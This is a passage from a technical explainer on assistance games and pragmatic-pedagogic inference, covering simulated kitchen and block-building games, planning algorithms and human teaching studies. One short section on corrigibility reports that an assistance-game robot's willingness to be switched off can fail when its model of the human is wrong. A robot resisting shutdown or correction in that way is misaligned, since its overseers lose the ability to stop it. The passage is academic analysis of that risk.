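After a wait, soup has a weight of 0.199 and salad has 0.8 × 0.007 = 0.005. The robot is now 97% sure of soup, so it does purée the tomatoes. Her choices and its interpretation fit each other, and the team makes the right dish 99.3% of the time, compared with 80% for the literal robot. (The equations have another solution, in which the robot adds spinach after every wait, and it also succeeds only 80% of the time.)

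The human who wants soup waits in both cases, because waiting always gives her the best chance of getting it. If she wanted salad, her choice would depend on the robot. With a pragmatic robot she would add the spinach, so her waiting is strong evidence that she wants soup. As with the lawn, the robot learns from an option she did not take.

This also requires her to be fairly reliable. The odds of soup against salad start at 1 to 4, and a wait multiplies them by e^β. If β is below about 1.39, salad is still more likely after a wait, and the robot can't sensibly purée the tomatoes. With β = 1, it would be only 40% sure of soup.

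Fisac and colleagues solved a longer version with the same two recipes, with a similar result. The human wanted soup, but the robot at first believed that she wanted salad. When she waited on the second turn, a pragmatic robot inferred that she wanted soup, because a pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, and they completed the soup. A literal robot failed to work out what she wanted, although it also planned ahead with a full POMDP. Her actions were identical in both runs, so the outcomes differed only because the robots interpreted those actions differently.

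### Four recipes

Fisac and colleagues then computed how often the team succeeds with four recipes, all equally likely to the robot at the start. They compared a literal human and a literal robot, which they call IRL, with the pair in pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium:

| How reliable the human is | IRL | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| β = 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| β = 5 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
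| makes no mistakes | 0.71 | 1.00 |

With a very unreliable human, both pairs do about as well as a robot that picks one of the four recipes at random. The equilibrium pair's advantage is largest at β = 5, where its success rate is more than double the IRL pair's. At β = 2.5, the equilibrium pair does about as well as the IRL pair does with a human who never errs, so mutual understanding makes up for much of the human's unreliability.

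The humans in this table are simulated, and they choose by the same rule that the robot assumes. The comparison also changes both players at once. In the IRL column, the human ignores the robot's inferences and the robot expects this, while in the equilibrium column, the human teaches and the robot expects teaching. We therefore cannot tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

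### Searching over the robot's plans

Larger games are hard to solve because the coordinator has more decision rules to choose from as the number of recipes grows. If each player can prepare one of two ingredients or nothing, each has three actions. With two recipes, there are 3² = 9 ways to assign the human an action for each recipe, and the robot has three actions, so the coordinator has 27 options per turn. With six recipes, it has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187.

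*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the human's lists from the search. Its method considers whole plans for the robot, each made up of an action now and a further plan for each action the human might take in reply. The human knows her own goal, so for any candidate robot plan, the planner can calculate what each of her actions would lead to instead of trying every possible list for her. This leaves only the robot's three actions as options, however many recipes there are.

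The spinach example has two plans worth comparing. For each one the planner calculates how often the team would succeed under each goal, and then averages using the robot's initial belief:

| What the robot does after a wait | Success if she wants soup | Success if she wants salad | Average at 80% salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| purées the tomatoes | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| adds spinach | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

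The robot purées the tomatoes, as in the better solution above. Comparing plans avoids the circularity because a plan lists the robot's response to each of the human's actions instead of to each belief, so the human's best reply to a plan does not depend on how the robot would update its belief.

Malik and colleagues proved that this shortcut still finds an optimal policy when the human is rational. The method also works with a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choice probabilities depend only on the values of her actions. Fisac and colleagues' equations assume the Boltzmann rule, which is only one of the rules that meet this condition.

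They timed their method against the standard one in a kitchen with two ingredients. With two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and theirs took 0.07. With three, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the standard method ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes, while theirs solved six recipes in 0.31 seconds. They also built the shortcut into two approximate methods and solved a kitchen with about 10¹⁰ states.

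The general problem remains hard despite these gains. Fisac and colleagues note that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider planning over beliefs still too slow for a robot to do while it works, so they look for games that can be solved with one round of reasoning.

### A human who waits to be understood

Solving larger games let Malik and colleagues look at what the human does in them. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich, made of one portion of meat and two of bread, or a soup, made of one portion of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. On each turn, each player can prepare one portion of an ingredient or nothing. The robot begins by preparing meat.

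A literal human who wants soup starts with one of the three ingredients at random, and one who wants a sandwich starts with meat or bread at random. If she starts with bread, a literal robot that initially gave the two meals even odds becomes only 60% sure that she wants a sandwich, since (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. The robot can be certain of her goal only if she starts with tomatoes, which a human who wants soup does a third of the time.

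In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup always starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. When she waits, the robot infers that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. Malik and colleagues call the wait pure signalling, because a person cooking alone would only lose a turn by waiting.

Waiting delays the team less than it would delay a lone cook. After the robot prepares the meat, the sandwich still needs two portions of bread, and the human and robot can each prepare one on the next turn. Waiting also isn't the only signal that would work. If everyone who wanted soup started with tomatoes, a human who never made mistakes could ask for a sandwich just as clearly by preparing bread.

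Malik and colleagues compared the optimal pair with a literal pair in kitchens with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes. The optimal pair always prepared the right recipe, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

### Which player produces the gain?

In a further experiment with three ingredients and four recipes, Malik and colleagues varied the human and the robot separately. The human either taught or behaved literally, and either made no mistakes or chose by the Boltzmann rule. They trained the robot to expect each of these four humans in turn and measured how often the team made the right recipe:

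| Actual human | Robot expects teaching, no mistakes | Robot expects teaching, some mistakes | Robot expects literal, no mistakes | Robot expects literal, some mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teaches, no mistakes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| teaches, some mistakes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| literal, no mistakes | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| literal, some mistakes | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

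The matched literal pair that makes no mistakes succeeds 70% of the time. The rate rises to 100% if only the human begins to teach, and to 74% if only the robot begins to expect teaching. So nearly all of the gain in this game came from the human. Her signals were apparently clear enough for a literal robot to understand, unlike the wait in ChefWorld.

The robot's interpretation matters more when the human makes mistakes and the robot allows for them. A literal human and a literal robot succeed 48% of the time. If the human teaches, this rises to 75%, and if the robot also expects teaching, it rises to 97%. But if the robot expects teaching and the human is literal, they succeed 41% of the time, less often than when both are literal. These results give designers more reason to encourage users to teach than to build a robot that assumes they do.

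Malik and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wider range of simulated humans, including some who sometimes acted at random and some who got a small reward of their own whenever they waited. Teams with a human who taught still did much better and were less affected by her faults.

### Twelve people in a virtual kitchen

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, mostly men with technical backgrounds, all aged 18 to 25. Each person had two turns to prepare a given recipe with a virtual robot, and could not finish it without the robot's help. Everyone worked with both a pragmatic and a literal robot, four times each, as the number of possible recipes rose from two to five.

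Across all the tasks, the pragmatic robot did only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no real difference with two, three or four. This makes sense if the robot can easily tell a small number of recipes apart however it interprets a person's choices. But each robot played only 12 games with five recipes, so the result could easily change in a larger study.

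Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot, and nine found it easier to work with. The researchers had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that did not, and these labels may have influenced their ratings. But many participants said they behaved in much the same way with both robots. One described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. If people teach whichever robot they are given, the study compares the two robots' interpretations more directly than Fisac and colleagues' table does. However, the study's tasks were only two turns long, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that people may find teaching harder over longer tasks.

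### Can two goals end up with the same action?

Wang and colleagues classify Fisac and colleagues' model as one step of mutual reasoning followed by a choice of the single best action. They object that this can assign the same action to several goals.

Consider a human with three possible goals and three possible actions:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
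| Goal 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Goal 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Each row gives a literal human's choice probabilities for one goal. Each column also adds up to 1, so the same numbers are a literal robot's beliefs after each action if it starts with equal odds on every goal. The first action is the best evidence for both goal 1 and goal 2. If the human always picks the best evidence, they never use the second action, and the robot can't tell these two goals apart. Sinkhorn iteration with a large λ uses the whole table. It gives the second action to goal 1 and the first to goal 2, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14 is larger than the 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 from swapping them.

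However, Wang and colleagues' description does not match the equations. In Fisac and colleagues' model, the human chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and Wang and colleagues use the same rule for her in their own derivation. Only the robot always takes the best action, and it is choosing how to help, with no goal of its own to convey. The reasoning also does not stop after one step, because the human's choices and the robot's interpretation form a fixed point on every turn.

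The concern is still reasonable, because a human with a high β nearly always takes her best action too. Suppose that the robot sees her action and then does one of three jobs, one for each goal, and that the right job earns a reward of 1. Her actions carry no penalty, and β = 5. In one solution to the equations, each goal has its own action, and the team succeeds 98.7% of the time. In another, the robot does job 1 after the first or second action and job 3 after the third. A human with goal 2 then cannot get her job done, so she picks an action at random. After every action, goal 1 or goal 3 is still more likely than goal 2, so the robot never changes its interpretation, and the team succeeds only 66% of the time.

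So the equations alone do not guarantee that the robot can recognise every goal. Malik and colleagues' search would choose the better solution here because it compares the success rates of whole plans.

The human does not always need a different action for each goal, though, because the players only need the robot to act well. If two recipes both begin with chopped tomatoes, she can start the same way for either one and show which she wants on a later turn.

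Wang and colleagues also object that always taking the best action makes behaviour change abruptly. This happens in the spinach example. If the human waits, a robot that was 99% sure she wants salad will purée the tomatoes, because her waiting makes it 60% sure she wants soup. A robot that was 99.5% sure will add the spinach. Suppose she wants salad and thinks the robot is 99.5% sure of it. She sees no need to add the spinach herself and waits half the time. If the robot is only 99% sure, she gets soup whenever she waits.

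## When is one round of mutual reasoning enough?

Planning over the robot's beliefs is slow, and the equilibrium equations can have poor solutions as well as good ones. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described a class of assistance games in which both problems can be avoided. In these games, the human reasons once about a literal robot, the robot reasons once about that human, and the resulting pair of policies is already optimal.

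### The chain

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's sequence consists of the literal human H0, the literal robot R1, the pedagogic human H2 and the pragmatic robot R3, and each player after H0 models the one before. R1 updates its belief and then picks a reply by the Boltzmann rule with reliability βᴿ. H2 works out how R1 would reply to each of her actions and chooses one by the Boltzmann rule with reliability βᴴ. R3 interprets the human's action as H2's and takes the best reply.

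Let Qᴼ(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the value of a pair of actions to a team whose robot knows the goal. The O stands for "oracle". If b⁺ is the literal robot's belief after it sees the human's action, then R1 and H2 choose like this:

πᴿ¹(aᴿ | s, b⁺, aᴴ) ∝ exp(βᴿ Σ b⁺(θ) Qᴼ(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

Qᴴ²(s, b, aᴴ; θ) = Σ πᴿ¹(aᴿ | s, b⁺, aᴴ) Qᴼ(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

The first sum runs over goals and the second over robot actions. H2 then chooses in proportion to exp(βᴴ Qᴴ²).

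Using Qᴼ while the robot is still unsure assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step. This is the QMDP approximation. It is quick to compute because it only requires planning for each goal as if that goal were known. The survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that it gives an upper bound on the reward the team can achieve. But *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls the assumption strong and crude, because a planner that uses it assigns no value to gathering information later. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) predicts the same fault with several cooperating agents.

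In an assistance game, this means that R1 never waits to see what the human does next, though Fisac and colleagues' robot may. H2 likewise places no value on teaching that helps the robot only two turns later.

### Two blocks left

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example is a building game with shapes like those in Tetris. The human and the robot have two blocks left, and each places one, the human first. A block can go at the side of the structure or on top. One possible goal needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one of each. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the team's reward is:

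| Human places | Robot places | Reward if she wants both at the side | Reward if she wants one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

A literal human who wants both at the side always places hers there. One who wants one of each can start with either, so she starts at the side half the time. Let b be the robot's starting belief that she wants both at the side. When she places a block at the side, the literal robot's belief becomes

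b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

The belief can't go higher than this even if she never makes a mistake, because someone with the other goal would often have done the same. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. The same ceiling applied to the walker who kept to the pavement, where it was 2/3 when b was 1/2. In general, if the action is one of k best actions for her goal and one of m for a single rival goal, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). When m = k, a literal robot learns nothing from the action.

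The robot's reply determines whether the ceiling does any harm. Let p be the robot's belief after the side placement. It expects a value of 2p from a second block at the side and 2(1 − p) from a block on top, so it places its block on top whenever p is below 1/2. Solving 2b/(1 + b) < 1/2 gives b < 1/3.

Suppose b = 0.2 and the human wants both blocks at the side. If she places her block there, the robot's belief rises to 1/3, and it puts its block on top. If she puts hers on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants one of each and puts its block at the side. Either way, the team builds the wrong structure. The walker could slowly convince the robot by continuing to keep to the pavement, but the builder gets no second move.

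### Breaking the tie

A literal human who wants one of each sees no difference between her two moves. A pedagogic human does, because she expects the literal robot to make mistakes sometimes, and to make them less often when it is more certain of the goal.

Keep b = 0.2 and set βᴿ = 1. After a side placement, the literal robot only leans towards one of each, so it places its own block at the side 34% of the time. After a top placement, it is certain that she wants one of each and places its block on top, which would be a mistake, only 12% of the time. The average reward for each of her moves is then:

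| She wants | Places at the side | Places on top |
|---|---|---|
| both at the side | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| one of each | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has its own best move. As βᴴ grows, a human who wants one of each almost never starts at the side. So a pragmatic robot that sees a block there goes from 20% sure to certain that she wants both at the side, and it completes the right structure. The same preferences hold for every b between 0 and 1, since the literal robot is always less sure after a side placement than after a top one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the resulting code to a focal point, a solution that stands out to both players without discussion.

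R3 makes no mistakes, but it needs the human to plan as if the robot sometimes slips. When b is below 1/3, a literal robot that never slipped would always complete one of each, so a human who wanted that would get 2 whatever she did, and one who wanted both at the side would get 0. Neither would have a reason to prefer one move, so the human's choices would give the robot no information.

### When the lesson is free

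The theorem needs two conditions, and the block game meets both.

The first condition uses the pedagogic leverage map, which assigns a set of human actions to each goal. The map assigns a goal all of the pedagogic human's best actions for it if none of them is also best for another goal, and the empty set otherwise. In the block game, it assigns "side" to one goal and "top" to the other. The map is fully populated if it assigns at least one action to every goal.

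The second condition is zero-cost pedagogy. After any action the map assigns to a goal, it must still be possible for the team to earn the oracle value, which is the most it could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start. A game that meets both conditions at a given state and belief is action-separable there.

The theorem is that in an action-separable game, the policies of H2 and R3 form an optimal pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium as βᴴ and βᴿ grow without limit. The proof has three steps:

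1. A perfectly rational H2 takes only actions assigned to her goal, and no human with another goal takes them, so R3 becomes certain of the truth.
2. The lesson was free, so the team can play from then on as if the robot had always known the goal, and it earns the oracle value.
3. No pair of policies can beat the oracle value under any goal, so this pair is optimal, and an optimal pair is always an equilibrium.

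This also explains why the chain's crude assumption about uncertainty, that the robot will know the goal after one step, does no harm here. In these games, the assumption is true.

The spinach ending in ChefWorld is another action-separable game. If the human waits, the literal robot might purée the tomatoes by mistake, so a human who wants salad has a reason to add the spinach immediately. Both dishes can still be made, so one round of reasoning leads to the better of the two solutions.

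The paperclip game is not action-separable. The human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward to make her goal clear, and the game has infinitely many goals but only three human actions. In an action-separable game, no two goals may share a human action, so there can't be more goals than actions. This limit also excludes building a house in Minecraft, where there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. One round can still do well in games that aren't action-separable, as it does in the paperclip game, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

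### The algorithm

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn the definitions into a procedure called Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response. The designer supplies the current state, the robot's belief and a finite βᴿ. For each human action, the procedure computes the literal robot's belief and its noisy reply, which give the pedagogic human's values. It then finds her best actions for each goal. If one of these actions is already assigned to another goal, or would reduce the team's reward, the procedure reports that the game is not action-separable and stops. Otherwise it returns the leverage map. The robot uses the map to infer the human's goal from her action, then does whatever is best for that goal.

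The running time of one round of mutual reasoning grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. A kitchen with six recipes and three actions per player has 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations to check. In the same kitchen, the coordinator has 2,187 options per turn. Malik and colleagues' faster planner still compares whole plans for the robot.

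The procedure needs the oracle values, so someone must first solve the task separately for each goal. This takes little compute when there are only six recipes.

### What "corrigible" means here

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call R3 corrigible, meaning that the human can steer it to any possible goal it had not completely ruled out, whatever else it believed before. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, the undergraduate thesis that preceded the paper, describes a corrigible robot as responsive to correction. The literal robot is incorrigible when b is below 1/3, because nothing the human does gets her both blocks at the side.

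The word "corrigible" usually covers more than this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a corrigible agent separate rewards for deferring to people, preserving their access to its off switch, telling the truth and limiting side effects, all of which take priority over its task reward. R3 has only the shared reward, so it would accept being switched off only if it concluded that the human wanted this.

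*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses an earlier proof that an assistance-game robot accepts shutdown in a simple off-switch game. The proof can fail if a wrong model leads the robot to compute the wrong probabilities. R3 has the same weakness, since its certainty comes entirely from its model of the human. A literal human who wants one of each and happens to start at the side will mislead it.

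### How rational must she be?

The theorem describes a human in the limit of perfect rationality. The block game shows how close to that limit a real person would have to be. Again assuming βᴿ = 1, this table gives the lowest βᴴ at which a side placement raises the pragmatic robot's belief above 1/2, which leads the robot to place its own block at the side too.

| Starting belief that she wants both at the side | Literal robot's ceiling | βᴴ needed |
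|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 10.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 267 |

Even a human with β = 5, who rarely errs when two actions differ in value by 1, falls short in the last two rows.

The required reliability rises steeply because the robot can learn from a side placement only if it expects a human with the other goal, one of each, to avoid the side. If the robot already gives one of each a probability of 99%, it will almost certainly do what she wants wherever she starts. By the values in the chain, she then prefers the top by only 0.017, and a human with βᴴ = 5 would still start at the side 48% of the time. So the pragmatic robot learns almost nothing from a side placement. The human therefore must be most rational when the robot is confident and mistaken, which is when it most needs correcting.

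The choice of βᴿ matters too. When b is below 1/3, the preference for the top shrinks exponentially as βᴿ grows, because the literal robot's slips become rare. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that βᴴ must then grow faster than

exp(βᴿ × 2(1 − 3b)/(1 + b)).

At b = 0.2, a human who wants one of each needs a βᴴ of about 10 to start on top 99% of the time when βᴿ is 1, about 67 when βᴿ is 5, and about 1,800 when βᴿ is 10. So a user who thinks the robot is dependable has less reason to teach it. A very small βᴿ also requires a large βᴴ, because the robot's reply then hardly depends on what it believes. As βᴿ shrinks, βᴴ must grow faster than 1/βᴿ. When b is 1/3 or more, βᴴ does not need to keep growing as βᴿ becomes large.

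Lazarski and Fernández Fisac plot these effects for the block game, mostly with βᴿ = 1. They tested only this game, and they modeled the humans in it with formulas rather than recruiting participants.

### Goals that share a best action

The theorem allows two goals to share a best action for the literal human, as they do in the block game. It does not cover games in which the two goals still share a best action for the pedagogic human. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this second case split leverage and leave it for later work.

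One round of mutual reasoning can fail even in very simple games, because it can only amplify existing differences in how literal humans with different goals behave. Suppose the human wants one of two jobs done and can press either of two buttons, which have no effect of their own. The literal human presses one at random whichever job she wants, so the literal robot learns nothing from her choice, and the pedagogic human has no reason to prefer either button. The procedure then returns failure, although the players would always succeed if they could agree on one button per job.

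In other games, the best first step is the same for several goals. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers the person to a state where the goals call for different actions. It measures how much the likely next actions differ between goals, and weighs this against progress on the task. In one example, salad and stew share many ingredients. The robot finishes fetching them but puts none in the pan or the bowl. The person then has to put the kale in one or the other, which shows which dish she wants.

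Ghose and colleagues report earlier and more accurate guesses than rival methods, both in simulated cooking with 30 recipes and on a real robot. Their method doesn't need the human to teach, and it also worked in hide-and-seek, where the person has good reason to keep her plan secret. A robot could combine the two approaches by steering toward a state where the game becomes action-separable, though the first few steps would then need the planning ahead that the QMDP approximation leaves out.

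### Do people break ties this way?

Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, tested human helpers in a task similar to the block example. They analysed 80 pairs of people who played online with coloured blocks in three rooms. One player had a secret goal out of 48 possible goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, but nobody asked this player to teach. The other player could move a block or pass.

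Often several first moves brought the goal equally close. In one layout, moving a blue block straight to room C was consistent with six possible goals, while clearing a green block off a blue one was consistent with twelve. Players' useful first moves tended to rule out more goals than useful moves picked at random (p = 0.002). The theory needs this kind of tie-breaking, and the players did it without instructions. However, some of them may have made the most obvious move without considering the helper. Even moving the blue block left six goals possible, so the helper could not be certain after one step.

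People may also not reason as deeply as H2, who takes two steps beyond H0 because she reasons about a robot that reasons about H0. In the model of strategic play from Camerer, Ho and Chong's *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, about 44% of players take at least two steps, which would get them as far as H2 if H0 counts as taking no steps. This comparison is rough because players who take no steps in that model choose at random, whereas H0 pursues a goal.

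Helpers were more cautious than R1 or R3. They passed on more than 40% of their first turns and helped more as the game went on. A model that, much like R1, considers only how useful each move would be under the likely goals predicted that helpers would usually make a useful move first. The model fitted better when Kumar and Steyvers made the helper more likely to pass while the two leading goals were close in probability. If people pass to learn more, they are gathering information, which has no value under the QMDP approximation.

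## How does the learned reward change when the human is read as a teacher?

A robot watching a person cannot see whether she is teaching, so it has to assume that she is or isn't, and this assumption changes the reward function it learns from the same action. In the paperclip game, a literal robot assumes she is an expert, who makes one paperclip and one staple only when θ = 0.5, while a pragmatic robot assumes she is a teacher, who does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

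| Human makes | Literal robot infers | Mean | Pragmatic robot infers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | θ below 0.5 | 0.25 | θ below 41/92 | 0.223 |
| one of each | θ = 0.5 | 0.5 | θ from 41/92 to 51/92 | 0.5 |
| two paperclips | θ above 0.5 | 0.75 | θ above 51/92 | 0.777 |

After the human makes one of each, both robots have the same mean estimate of θ, but the literal robot is certain of it. If her θ is actually 0.45, the literal robot gives the true value zero probability, and nothing she does later can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability. After she makes two paperclips, the pragmatic robot infers a stronger preference than the literal robot, since a teacher with a mild preference would have made one of each.

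These differences have no effect within the game, because both robots make the same batch. They matter when the robot uses its estimate for a job the human did not plan for. For example, after seeing two paperclips, the robot might have to choose between making 90 paperclips and making a batch of 80 paperclips and 32 staples. The literal robot estimates θ = 0.75, which values the batches at 67.5 and 68.0, so it makes the mixed one. The pragmatic robot estimates θ = 0.777, which values them at 69.9 and 69.3, so it makes 90 paperclips. If the human was teaching, the pragmatic robot's choice earns 0.64 more on average.

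### An inference that is too weak

In Milli and Dragan's grass example, a teacher walks on the pavement to show that the grass is forbidden, but a literal robot that starts with even odds becomes only 2/3 sure of this.

The literal robot still thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the grass is allowed, which can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a short cut over the lawn earns the team 3 if the grass is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't. The literal robot expects 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 0.33 from the short cut, so it walks on forbidden grass right after a lesson meant to prevent this. The human has to repeat the lesson by walking on the pavement again. The robot is then 4/5 sure of a ban, expects a loss of 0.2 from the short cut and keeps off the grass.

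This mistake slows the robot's learning, but more of the same evidence still moves the robot towards the truth, as long as the teacher's action is also the more likely one for a literal human with her goal.

### A signal mistaken for a preference

A literal robot can also learn something false from a good lesson. Suppose people may like walking on grass, dislike it or not care, and the robot assigns equal probability to each. A literal human who likes grass always crosses the lawn, one who doesn't care crosses half the time, and one who dislikes it never does. When the robot sees someone cross, it gives "likes grass" a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

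Suppose the person doesn't care about grass and crossed only to show that the robot may cross too. If everyone who doesn't care does this, they are as likely to cross as people who like grass, so the robot should assign probability 1/2 to each possibility. It should learn only that she doesn't dislike grass.

The error can change what the robot does. Suppose that on its next trip, a short cut over the grass saves 2 but loses 4 if the human dislikes grass. The robot can also add a loop around the lawn, which lowers the reward by 1 but adds 1.8 if she likes it. If a literal robot has seen her stay on the pavement, it avoids the short cut, so a human who doesn't care about grass has a reason to cross it. If the literal robot has seen her cross, it takes the short cut and adds the loop, because it gives a probability of 2/3 to her liking the loop and so expects a gain of 2/3 × 1.8 = 1.2, which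 is more than 1. The pragmatic robot expects a gain of only 0.9 from the loop and leaves it out.

| Human who crossed | Literal robot earns | Pragmatic robot earns |
|---|---|---|
| likes grass | 2.8 | 2 |
| doesn't care | 1 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot does slightly better on average but worse for people who like grass, because crossing no longer distinguishes them from the others. They would need to give a stronger signal, such as a second lap.

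People also make extra loops when they only mean to show that something is safe. In Ho and colleagues' tile experiment, where safe coloured tiles were worth nothing, people who were showing the task returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing it. The two groups won about the same number of points. Looping over safe tiles lost no points, so these loops are no evidence that people will give up reward to teach.

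If rewards lose value with time, a literal robot can draw the strange conclusion from such a loop that staying on a tile forever is as good as reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is worth 10 from where she stands, with a discount factor of 0.95. Waiting one step loses her 0.5, so if she makes no mistakes, she lingers on a tile only if it is worth at least 0.5 per step. If it were worth more, she would never leave. Since she lingers and then leaves, the tile must be worth exactly 0.5 per step, which gives a discounted total of 10 if she stays forever.

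Ho and colleagues found that a literal learner benefits from teaching. They gave paths from both groups to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that searches for the feature weights under which the observed path is most probable. The weights it recovered from the showing paths were closer to the true ones. However, they capped every weight except the goal's at zero, so the algorithm could not conclude that a person liked the colour she was circling on. A designer can't impose that cap in a kitchen or an office, where people like some things besides the goal.

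### What she could have done instead

As with the lawn, the pragmatic robot learns from the options the human passed up, so it has to know which options she had. If her machine in the paperclip game could make only pairs of the same item, her choice of two staples would imply just that θ is below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. A robot that didn't know about this limit would wrongly infer a mean of 0.223.

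The robot also has to know what the human expects it to do afterwards, because the thresholds of 41/92 and 51/92 depend on the size of the robot's batch.

When the human is teaching, the robot can tell apart some reward functions that share an optimal policy. Experts with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.45 both always make two staples, so the literal robot's odds between the two values stay the same however many demonstrations it sees. A teacher makes two staples at 0.1 and one of each at 0.45, so one demonstration is enough. But the pragmatic robot can't distinguish 0.45 from 0.5, which an expert's action would do. The teacher chooses demonstrations to suit the robot's next task, so the robot learns the reward in more detail where the task requires it, at the expense of detail elsewhere.

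### Choosing where to start

Another line of research has the robot interpret demonstrations literally and looks for the ones that teach it fastest. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012), the teacher chooses only where a demonstration starts, then always follows the best path for her goal. She never gives up reward to send a signal, so the robot can't mistake a signal for a preference.

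Each step of such a path rules out some reward functions. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and she takes action a in some state, then for every other action b,

wᵀ(μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0,

where w is the vector of weights and μₐ is the discounted total of each feature that she can expect after taking a. This inequality cuts the space of weights in half along a flat surface, and the true weights lie on the side that remains.

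Suppose a map has light and dark squares, crossing a dark square uses ten times as much energy as crossing a light one, and there is no discounting. If the human crosses two light squares to avoid one dark square, she shows that dark uses at least twice as much energy as light. If she starts where the detour is nine light squares and still takes it, she shows that dark uses at least nine times as much. If the two energy values could be anything between 0 and 1, the first demonstration leaves 25% of the possible pairs and the second leaves 5.6%. If she then starts where the detour is eleven light squares and crosses the dark one, 1% remains. The best starting points for teaching are those where the alternatives are nearly as good as the path she takes.

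Cakmak and Lopes estimate the remaining volume by drawing random weights and counting how many satisfy all the inequalities. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the demonstration that reduces this volume most. They compared it with optimal demonstrations from random starting points on four navigation tasks. Reaching similar performance took about 16 times as many random-start demonstrations on two tasks and about 8 times as many on the other two.

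They then asked 80 people to teach the same tasks on the web, ten for each task with and without guidance. Clicking a square drew the best path from there, so participants chose only the starting points. The guidance was to show every type of terrain and start where several routes were good. It was not specific to the task.

| What the robot should learn | Optimal teachers without guidance | Optimal teachers with guidance | Volume left without guidance | Volume left with guidance | Best possible |
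|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both terrains cost the same | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| dark costs ten times as much | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| two targets are worth the same | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| one target is worth twice the other | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

In total, 5 of 40 people taught optimally without guidance and 17 of 40 with it. In the tests Cakmak and Lopes report, the reduction in volume is significant only for the dark terrain, though they name the task with two equal targets in their text. Even with guidance, people left far more uncertainty than necessary. Some assumed the longest path would be the most informative, and others started too close to the goal. A robot that expected ideal teaching would have misjudged most of these people, even though a $4 prize gave them a reason to teach well.

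Researchers are still working on how to train people to teach robots. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) addresses this for physical skills, where the robot learns a reward function from a person's demonstrations. It aims to find near-optimal demonstrations of an example task, guide novices towards using them, and test whether the novices then teach a different skill better too. The approach requires computing good demonstrations, which the paper describes as intractable for many complex skills.

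### The rewards a demonstration leaves open

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) dropped the requirement that the learner identify the true reward weights. It is enough that all the weights the learner still considers possible lead to the same behaviour. They define the behavioural equivalence class of a policy as the set of weights for which that policy is optimal, and they look for the fewest demonstrations that narrow the learner's possibilities to this set.

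Their example is a grid of six cells with the exit in the top left corner and a grey cell beside it. From the top right corner, the short way out passes through the grey cell and takes two moves, while the way around takes four. With a discount factor of 0.9, going around is best if

w_grey ≤ (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) w_white = 2.539 w_white,

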